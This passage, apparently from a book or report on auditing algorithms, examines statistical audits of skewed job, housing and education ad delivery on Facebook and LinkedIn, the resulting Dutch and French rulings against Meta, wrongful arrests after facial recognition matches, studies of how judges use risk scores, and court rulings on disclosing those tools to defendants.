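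Only a difference between the two ads' audiences counts as evidence about how the platform treats their content. If both ads reach 60 percent women, the cause may be that more women were online that day.

### Testing whether the gap could be chance

Suppose each ad gets 1,000 impressions (showings), and women receive 55 percent of them for the first ad and 45 percent for the second. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

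z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, *p* is the share for both ads combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of impressions. The combined share is 50 percent, so the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002), or about 0.022. The gap of 0.10 is about 4.5 standard errors, so z is about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in fewer than one in 100,000 audits. Researchers commonly require a z of at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance produces about one time in 20.

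With only 100 impressions per ad, the same percentages would give a z of 1.4, and the auditor could conclude nothing.

The test assumes that every impression is independent. If the 1,000 impressions came from 500 people who each saw the ad twice, z would fall to about 3.2. Ali and colleagues avoided much of this problem by counting the people reached. One person may still see both ads, and only the platform has data on how often that happens.

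An auditor who makes many comparisons also needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance. Ali and colleagues compared ads for 11 jobs, which makes 55 pairs, so they divided their 1 percent significance level by 55. Most of the differences were still significant.

### How Facebook's software responded to pictures

In their simplest comparison, Ali and colleagues ran an ad for bodybuilding and an ad for cosmetics. The first reached an audience of over 75 percent men on average, and the second over 90 percent women. When they removed parts of the ads and put them back one at a time, they found that the picture affected who saw the ad far more than the headline or the text did.

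The gap was there from the start, which suggests that it didn't arise from the software learning from men's clicks on the bodybuilding ad. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

The researchers then made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that users saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. In a test on users across the United States, men made up about 60 percent of the audience for ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects, and about 45 percent when the subjects were stereotypically female. The visible versions gave similar results. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been analyzing the images and predicting who would be interested. It may well have learned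 to do so from users' reactions to earlier ads.

The same thing happened with ads for real opportunities. The lumber industry ads reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent White, while the supermarket cashier ads reached 85 percent women and the taxi ads 75 percent Black users. The audiences for housing ads also differed by race, with White users making up an estimated 27 percent of the audience for luxury rentals and 49 percent for cheap houses for sale.

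### Jobs with equal qualifications

A platform could defend these results by arguing that it showed each job to the people best qualified for it. US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job really requires. A comparison of lumberjacks with cashiers can't rule out this defense, because the two jobs need different skills.

In a 2021 study, Imana and colleagues paired ads for the same job at two employers whose workforces differ in gender makeup. If the software responded only to qualifications, both ads in a pair would reach about the same share of women.

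| Job | Workforce with more men | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of such jobs at jewelry stores |

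Each pair of ads ran three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine runs showed a significant gap. The Domino's ad, for example, reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, even though the two driving jobs have similar requirements. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant gap, which was barely significant and went against the stereotype. Chance alone would produce at least one significant result in nine tests more than a third of the time.

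The finding on LinkedIn is weaker than the one on Facebook. LinkedIn doesn't report its viewers' gender, so the researchers had to encode gender as location, using only men from half of North Carolina's counties and only women from the other half. LinkedIn also hides the count for any county with two or fewer viewers, which removed between 31 and 44 percent of the viewers from the data in one set of runs. Among the remaining viewers in that set, women made up 49 percent for the Domino's driver ads and 54 percent for Instacart's. That difference has a z-score of about 1.6, so it could be chance, but with a sample that small the study could easily miss a real gap of five points. The engineering ads in the same set differed by less than one point.

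Most of these ads were set to reach people likely to apply, so Facebook could have argued that it was only doing what the advertiser wanted. The researchers reran the Facebook ads with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank but were still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job category. An employer who wants a balanced audience should therefore choose the broader goal but not expect it to eliminate the gaps.

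The study makes the defense based on qualifications very hard to sustain for these jobs. It doesn't rule out that more women than men are interested in driving for Instacart, and that the software predicted this correctly.

### Ads for colleges

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the same idea to race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Black students make up 25 percent of enrollment at US for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. For-profit colleges have historically aimed their marketing at racial minorities, and their students have higher loan default rates and lower earnings than comparable students elsewhere.

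The researchers paired for-profit colleges with public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They first ran neutral ads showing a campus or a logo, then ads that the colleges themselves had used, with a Black person pictured for the for-profit college and a White person for the public one. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of Black viewers was for the for-profit college than for the public one. The second figure in each cell comes from repeating the test with the locations swapped.

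| Colleges (for-profit and public) | Neutral ads | Colleges' own ads |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6, 7 | 10, 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3, 2 | 12, 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4, 5 | 9, 12 |

All the gaps were in the same direction, and all but the gap of 2 were statistically significant. In a further test, the researchers advertised three for-profit colleges that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. An ad for one of them, DeVry University, reached an audience that was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for the public college's ad.

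The neutral ads are better evidence about the platform than the colleges' own ads, because the colleges chose the faces in their own ads and so share responsibility for the effect. But even the neutral ads carried the colleges' names, and a user may know a college because relatives went there. To limit this familiarity, the researchers avoided elite colleges and targeted people in a state where none of the colleges was based, but they couldn't eliminate it. They argue that under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, Meta would have to explain and justify the gap.

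By then, Meta had begun to adjust how it delivered housing, job and credit ads, after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, but the adjustment did not cover education ads.

### What outside tests cannot show

A paired-ad audit can show that the platform treated two ads differently, but not what happened inside the system. Researchers could tell from the invisible pictures that Facebook's software analyzed images, but they couldn't tell which facts about users the software combined with the images, or whether a user's recorded gender was one of them.

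The audits also can't measure the harm to any individual. Some women who missed the Domino's ad would never have applied, and others may have found the opening elsewhere. An auditor could in principle check whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of seeing an ad, but that would require individual users' profiles, which only the platform has.

An audit's results also may not hold for other ads. Ali and colleagues caution that although their lumberjack ads reached mostly White men, other lumberjack ads may not. Platforms can change their software at any time, so a result from 2021 can't establish how Meta delivers job ads now.

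Comparing paired ads can also miss a skew that affects both equally. If a platform showed every job ad mainly to men, both ads in a pair would reach the same small share of women, and the test would find no difference. An auditor who suspects this could add a third ad unrelated to jobs. Ali and colleagues did something similar in their housing test, adding an ad that linked to Google.

### Obstacles for auditors

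Most platforms forbid test accounts, so an auditor who simulates users as AdFisher did risks losing access. Imana and colleagues avoided this risk in 2021 by using only features open to any advertiser. They note that platforms have sometimes blocked researchers' and journalists' attempts to make them more transparent.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The 2021 study required nearly $5,000 in ads and several months of work, and Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500. A civil rights group could afford one such audit but would find it harder to repeat it every few months to check for changes.

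The lack of demographic data is more serious, because the method depends on knowing who is in the audience. An auditor without a list like North Carolina's can compare only the groups that the platform reports. *Into the Unknown*, a May 2026 paper, addresses the related problem of correcting skewed ad delivery when demographic data are missing. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 Anadolu Agency interview, Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann says she suspects that race and migrant background also affect who sees job ads on Facebook. However, the tests behind her organization's complaint could detect only differences by gender and age.

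### The platforms' replies

In one US lawsuit, Facebook argued that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." The paired-ad audits contradict this, since the audiences differed even though the advertiser made the same choices for both ads.

Meta has also pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the audits measured how the ads were delivered.

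A better reply is that the system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most, as a Facebook spokesperson told the campaign group Global Witness. Few people would object to this for cosmetics ads. It is a problem for job ads because a prediction that is correct about women in general is still wrong for some women, such as the 1 in 100 in the invented auction who would have clicked on the job ad but never saw it.

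### From job ads to a ruling against Meta

Global Witness used a simpler method than the academics. In 2022 and 2023, it took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and advertised them on Facebook, with neutral wording and pictures, in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, overall, men were 90.9 percent of those who saw ads for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women were 78.6 percent of those who saw ads for jobs such as preschool teacher.

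Women made up about 9 percent of one audience and 79 percent of the other, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But the jobs required different qualifications, so this audit could not rule out that qualifications explained the gap, the defense that Imana and colleagues had tested in 2021.

Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French Fondation des Femmes used the findings in four complaints to equality bodies and data protection authorities in their two countries. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears complaints under Dutch equal treatment law, ruled on February 18, 2025. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, describe its reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute first decided that showing job ads is a service, and the law forbids companies to discriminate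 when they provide services. It then accepted that the Global Witness tests had established a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta had to rebut.

The Institute ruled against Meta, finding that the company had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it, and had not shown that it did so. According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used age, interests, location and gender, which the audit alone could not have established. The complaint also alleged age discrimination. Global Witness had found that some age groups saw the ads more than others, but the Institute did not find discrimination by age, so a measured difference is not always enough to establish discrimination.

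The ruling shows that an outside audit can succeed in law without explaining the algorithm, provided that the law holds the company responsible for the result. The ruling's practical effect is less clear. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reported that the Institute had ordered Meta to change the algorithm, but the lawyers' account describes only a finding that Meta had broken the law. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor called the ruling a precedent for holding large technology companies to equality law, but she did not mention any change to the algorithm.

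### Proceedings in France and the United States

The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, the body found that Facebook's system treated users differently by gender, and that this was indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

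Real Women in Trucking (2022), an organization of women truck drivers, asked the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to investigate gender and age discrimination in Facebook's job ads. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that the company steers for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users and public college ads to White users. The 2024 audit measured the same pattern.

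In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams refused Meta's request to dismiss the case. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* reports that the court called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims. The article also describes the case as the first to challenge discrimination by Meta in education ads, and one of the few to concern ad delivery alone. The decision doesn't establish that the allegations are true, but the Equal Rights Center can now seek internal records from Meta to prove them. Those records could show how the software selects the people who see an ad, which no outside audit has been able to do.

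## Testing what people do with the output

Ad platforms act on their predictions automatically, while police forces and courts have a person review the software's output before making a decision. They cite that review as a safeguard when tests show that the software makes mistakes. After the National Physical Laboratory found more false matches for Black and Asian people, the Home Office's *Summary* reported that the police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public." A government answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Police* described a match as "only ever one piece of intelligence." These are claims about how officers behave, and auditors can test them as they test software.

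### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following March, an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on a dim still from the store's video, which showed a man in a cap looking down. The software returned 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, an old driver's license photo of Robert Williams, who lived in a Detroit suburb. Her report included a warning in bold capitals that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause, the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest.

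A detective then showed a lineup of Williams's photo and five others to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate signed a warrant. In January 2020 police arrested him in his front yard while his wife and two young daughters watched, and held him for about 30 hours. When the detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show them the difference. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

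The match had gone through an examiner, a detective, a witness and a magistrate, but all their evidence about the thief's identity came from the same video.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to rules that a court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup.
- They may not put a matched person in a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
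- Officers who use the technology must have training in its risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department must review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

The second rule would have stopped the case against Williams before the contractor saw his picture.

### Why a lineup repeats the match

Police normally build a photo lineup by placing the suspect's picture among fillers, which are pictures of similar-looking people known to be innocent. This method assumes that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. Face search breaks this assumption because the software selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that the fillers resemble the suspect, so they usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who picks the closest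 face will therefore tend to pick the suspect.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the suspect has a 20 percent chance of being guilty, or odds of one to four. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six and raises the chance to 60 percent. But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50 percent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the chance to 23 percent. The two lineups look the same to the detective.

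In more than half of the US cases known to the ACLU, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a set of photos. Police could make such lineups fairer by using the software's other candidates as fillers, because they also look like the culprit. But police would first have to establish that those people were innocent.

### How well people compare faces

Human review is a weaker safeguard than the official assurances suggest. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*, tested people on lists of candidates that software had selected from a large database of passport photos. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but still made errors on roughly three lists in ten.

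The task is hard because the software leaves reviewers only the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on difficult pictures, where a human reviewer may be unable to correct them. The results for specialists suggest that selection and long training help, but that practice alone does little.

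### The known cases, and three from Jacksonville

By July 2026 the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known cases of US police wrongly arresting someone after relying on a false facial recognition match. That count appears to omit a Kentucky arrest, because the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) does not list Kentucky among the states. Another case became public in September, so the total is probably at least 17. The true number could be much higher, because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, at the request of a Maryland force in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. Cases also go uncounted when defendants never learn that police ran a search.

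Three of the cases involve Jacksonville, Florida. In one, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in nearby Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a facial recognition search on grainy pictures from the restaurant's cameras, and the results included Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. A restaurant employee who had not seen the crime then picked him from a photo lineup. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that when Dillon told police he had been far away at the time, they used the match to dispute his alibi.

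Dillon alleges in his lawsuit that the police already had evidence that pointed away from him. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of license plate readers had not found Dillon's vehicles in the area. He alleges that the officer left this evidence out of the warrant request. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. No court has yet ruled on Dillon's allegations.

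The same sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, for stealing a car. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. *Florida man's wrongful arrest suit* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina. The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox," but it could also have called Richardson's employer to check where he had been.

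Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes how deputies handcuffed a supermarket assistant manager, identified only as Nick, in front of customers and accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. A court temporarily separated him from his daughter, and the case cost him $45,000. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames officers who treated the software's candidate matches as probable cause.

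### The ruling in Kentucky

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a search using a still from the bank's camera. Uniting Now (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*, reports that the search led to two men, and that the lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

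On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his finding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. At this stage, the judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

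The ruling makes it riskier for an officer to rely on a match alone, but it would not clearly have protected Williams or Dillon, because in both cases the police could cite a witness who had picked the matched man from a lineup. Detroit's rules cover this gap by requiring corroboration other than a lineup.

Osorio's lawsuit also alleges that the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. Jacksonville Beach had a similar policy, and the Michigan examiner had printed the same warning on her report. None of these warnings included instructions on what an officer should do next. According to Dillon's lawsuit, the Jacksonville Beach policy did not specify what other evidence an officer needed before a lineup or a warrant, and it did not require a supervisor to review the request.

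### The British inspection

The British government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to find out how police use face searches and whether the software's bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarizes the findings in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match.

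The inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches, without enough of the checks that the official assurances had depended on. Forces also failed to record some searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. They also kept custody photos they should have deleted.

About 215,600 searches returned a possible match. That figure does not show how many matches were correct or how often an officer then questioned the wrong person. If one in a thousand of these matches led police to treat an innocent person as a suspect, about 216 people a year would be affected. Without complete records, the inspectorate cannot check whether the real number is higher or lower.

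British police have also been urged to use facial recognition more, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This is compatible with the inspectors' criticism, because a force can search more often and check the results more carefully.

### What police gain

Police have good reasons to want the technology. A South Wales Police study cited in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) found that identifying a suspect typically took minutes with face search and about fourteen days without it. The same force used pictures from a bus and other cameras to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off the bus, and he was sentenced to life. New York's police made 2,878 arrests in their first five years of using face recognition, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Metropolitan Police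 reported more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a year with live cameras, according to the legal scholar Gikay (2026).

These figures show that the technology finds suspects whom police would otherwise find later or never. They are weaker evidence of how reliable the arrests are, because they count wrongful arrests along with correct ones. The total of 17 known wrongful arrests leaves out any that nobody reported. A police force could measure reliability by following a random sample of matches until each case ended and counting how many pointed to the right person.

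The time saved is also a reason to corroborate the result, because an officer who gets a name in minutes instead of two weeks has time to spend a day finding out where that person was.

### Kentucky's judges and their risk scores

Judges have often done the opposite of these police officers. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Release without a money bond became the default for defendants with a low or moderate score, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

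Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the effect of a law on the use of risk assessments in bail decisions. If judges had always followed the recommendations, about 90 percent of defendants would have been released without a money bond at the first decision, but only 29 percent were. The law changed the kind of bail that judges set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and even that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial both rose somewhat.

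Stevenson found that the law did not deliver what supporters had promised, which was fewer people in jail without harming public safety. Critics had warned of wider racial gaps, but the law had no effect on the gap in detention within regions. The gap widened statewide because judges in mostly White rural areas relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) studied individual decisions about bail conditions rather than who ended up in jail. She compared Black and White defendants with similar scores before and after the law took effect. When the recommendation was release without a money bond, judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants. Part of the widening racial gap came from differences between judges, as in Stevenson's study, but some remained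 when she compared decisions by the same judge.

An audit of the software alone would have missed this. Even if the score had been perfectly calibrated by race, Black defendants would have gained less from it, because the judges' extra discretion worked against them. Albright's records don't include everything the judges heard, so some of the overrides may have had good reasons. But the law required judges to give a reason for each override, and a court could have read those reasons to see which overrides were justified.

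### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies. For drug and property crimes, the state aimed to keep the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound offenders out of prison. For sex crimes, a high score allows the judge to exceed the usual sentencing range.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac compared sentences before and after the state introduced the scores, and compared defendants on either side of a cutoff. The scores led judges to give high-scoring defendants longer sentences and low-scoring defendants shorter ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

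Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges systematically treated them leniently. Many judges would defend this leniency on the grounds that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, and a sentence is partly about blame. Overriding the scores made the tool less effective at preventing crime, but it may have made the sentences fairer. An auditor therefore needs to know what the judge was trying to achieve before calling an override an error.

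### A randomized trial in Dane County

Comparisons over time can mix the effect of a tool with the effects of other changes in the courts. Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by running an experiment. The county scored every defendant with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record. Whether the case number was even or odd determined whether the judge received the scores.

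Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* and found that giving the judge the scores had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterward. There were hints that the scores made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores. The existing racial differences hardly changed.

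Random assignment also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Because chance divided the cases, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

| | Judge saw the score | Judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, new arrest | 130 | 150 |
| Released without cash bail, no new arrest | 570 | 550 |
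| Cash bail, outcome without it unknown | 300 | 300 |

With the score, the judge released 20 more people who stayed out of trouble. Both halves started with about the same number of such people, so the judge must have imposed cash bail on about 20 fewer of them. The auditor still doesn't know how many such people had to post bail in either half, but does know how much the score changed that number.

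In *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real data. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm did better than New York's judges, but it was a more complex model trained on the city's own cases, while Dane County used a simple points system. The trial covered one county and a modest number of cases, so it could have missed a small benefit. It is still better evidence about how a tool works in a courtroom than a simulation in which everyone follows the tool's recommendations.

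### Following too closely and overriding unevenly

The officers in the wrongful arrest cases trusted the output too much, while Kentucky's judges mostly set it aside and did so unevenly. This is probably partly because a detective with a blurry picture and no suspect has nothing to weigh against a match, whereas a judge has a file, a defendant and a settled way of setting bail, and may be blamed if someone he released commits a crime.

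Albright's later work, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, supports the point about blame. She found that a recommendation to release made Kentucky judges about 40 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases, and argues that it protected them from blame if something went wrong. An algorithm's output could also protect an officer who wants to make a harsher decision, such as an arrest.

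Some reviewers do catch the software's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the county's tool show some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records, whereas the contractor in Detroit had only the video that had produced the match.

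### What to measure

**Override rates by group.** For people with the same recommendation, the agency counts how often reviewers choose a harsher or more lenient outcome for each group. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 1,000 moderate-risk Black defendants and 1,000 moderate-risk White defendants, and judges instead set a money bond for 400 of the Black defendants and 300 of the White defendants. None of that 100-person gap comes from the score. The agency should also calculate the rates for each judge, to separate differences between courts from unequal treatment within them. Neither a high nor a low override rate is good in itself, because a reviewer who never overrides may not be reviewing the cases, and one who always overrides makes the tool pointless.

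The best way to compare outcomes with and without the tool is to show reviewers its output in a random half of cases, as in Dane County. An agency that can't do this could introduce the tool in one office at a time, in random order. The agency should record the decisions, what happened afterward, and the gaps between groups.

To assess the quality of corroboration, a reviewer from outside the investigation lists the other evidence for each arrest that followed a match and asks whether each item would have existed if the software had returned a different person. Stolen goods found in the suspect's home pass this test, but a lineup built around the match and an officer's opinion that the two faces look alike do not. The reviewer also checks whether the police looked for evidence that would clear the suspect, such as time sheets, and whether they told the magistrate about it.

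The agency can test its reviewers by adding test searches for volunteers who are not in the database, so every candidate the software returns is wrong. If the software returns a false candidate in 10 percent of these searches, and reviewers forward 30 percent of those candidates, an innocent person's name reaches an investigator in 3 percent of searches. The agency should calculate this rate for each group, since reviewers may reduce the software's bias or add to it. The reviewers should not know which searches are tests.

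Reviewers may miss more errors when they have little time. Kentucky judges, for example, often set bail in phone calls that last a few minutes. An agency should log how long each review takes and how many cases each person handles in a shift, then compare the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in quick and slow reviews. If reviewers start missing false matches when they have less than ten minutes, an eight-hour shift with 100 reviews needs more than two people.

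## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

An agency that has tested its software and its reviewers will have error rates, thresholds, override rates and logs of individual cases. Few people could use all of this information, and some of it would harm others if made public. A defendant can't use an error rate unless he knows that a face search led to his arrest, and a regulator can do little with one defendant's file. The agency must therefore decide separately who should learn that a system is in use, how it works, how well it performs and why it produced a particular result.

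### Telling defendants about a face search

US police have been obscuring their use of face searches, which prevents defendants from contesting the results, according to Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops*. A defendant who doesn't know about the search knows only that a witness picked him from a lineup, and has no reason to ask how his picture got there.

Francisco Arteaga did find out, as *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a ruling by the state's Appellate Division, recounts. In November 2019 a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 and hit an employee with a pistol. A state intelligence center ran a facial recognition search on a still from the store's camera, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, where a detective chose his own still and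 named Arteaga as a "possible match." Two employees, one of whom had not been present at the robbery, then picked Arteaga from photo lineups.

Arteaga's lawyer asked the prosecutors for 13 items, including the name, version and source code of the software, its error rates, the original picture and every edited copy, the list of candidates with their scores, a description of the database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications. The prosecutors handed over the matched photo and the top candidates. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the New York police held the material and that witnesses, not the software, had identified Arteaga.

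The appeals court ordered the prosecutors to produce the other 11 items. The judges reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the lineup gave the witnesses no chance to choose the robber, who might be among the other candidates. The prosecutors objected that it was speculative to think the material would help Arteaga, but the judges replied that nobody could know without seeing it. They also refused to make Arteaga subpoena the New York police himself, because the police had run the search at the prosecution's request.

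Arteaga gained little from winning. The prosecutors said they could not supply the details because the match had been made in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. No court ever tested the match. The ruling helped at least one other man, who told Arteaga he was going home because of it.

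In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule. An informant had recognized a man in street footage recorded shortly before a murder, but knew him only by a nickname and an Instagram account. Police ran facial recognition searches on the account's profile photo, and one search ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates. No witness identified him as the killer. The state police later found no record of a search in the case, and the public defender's office told the court it was unclear where the results had come from.

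The prosecutors argued that the search was only an investigative tool and that they would not mention it at trial. The court unanimously ordered them to identify the software, its version, the database, the operator and the known error rates, and to show which picture the police had used, how they had edited it and what the search returned. It added that such basic information is the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. But if the prosecution shows good cause to protect the source code, the defendant must demonstrate a "particularized need" for it, and Miles's lawyer told the court he didn't know how helpful the code would be.

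That limit is sensible because a neural network's behavior depends mostly on the numbers it learned in training, so its source code reveals little about how it handled one blurry picture. An expert would learn more by rerunning the search with the unedited picture, and a lawyer would learn more by seeing that seven other people had ranked higher.

### Loomis and the secret formula

Loomis, unlike Arteaga, had his scores from the start and wanted to know how they were calculated. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The judge gave him six years in prison and five more under supervision.

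On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process because he could not check the accuracy of a secret method, the score described a group instead of him, and it took his sex into account. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so the two sides could not agree on how the program used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared men with other men.

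The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the justices pointed out that he had received the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could have disputed any of them or argued that other facts made the score wrong.

But the court also limited how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. The judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

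- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
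- the developer built it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt scores in general, but no way to tell whether a particular score is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court itself had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available." She had dissented when the court turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

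The requirement to give independent reasons is also easy to meet. Loomis's judge cited the risk tools when he ruled out probation, but he later said he would have given the same sentence without them, and that was enough to uphold the sentence.

### Is secrecy worse than unequal error rates?

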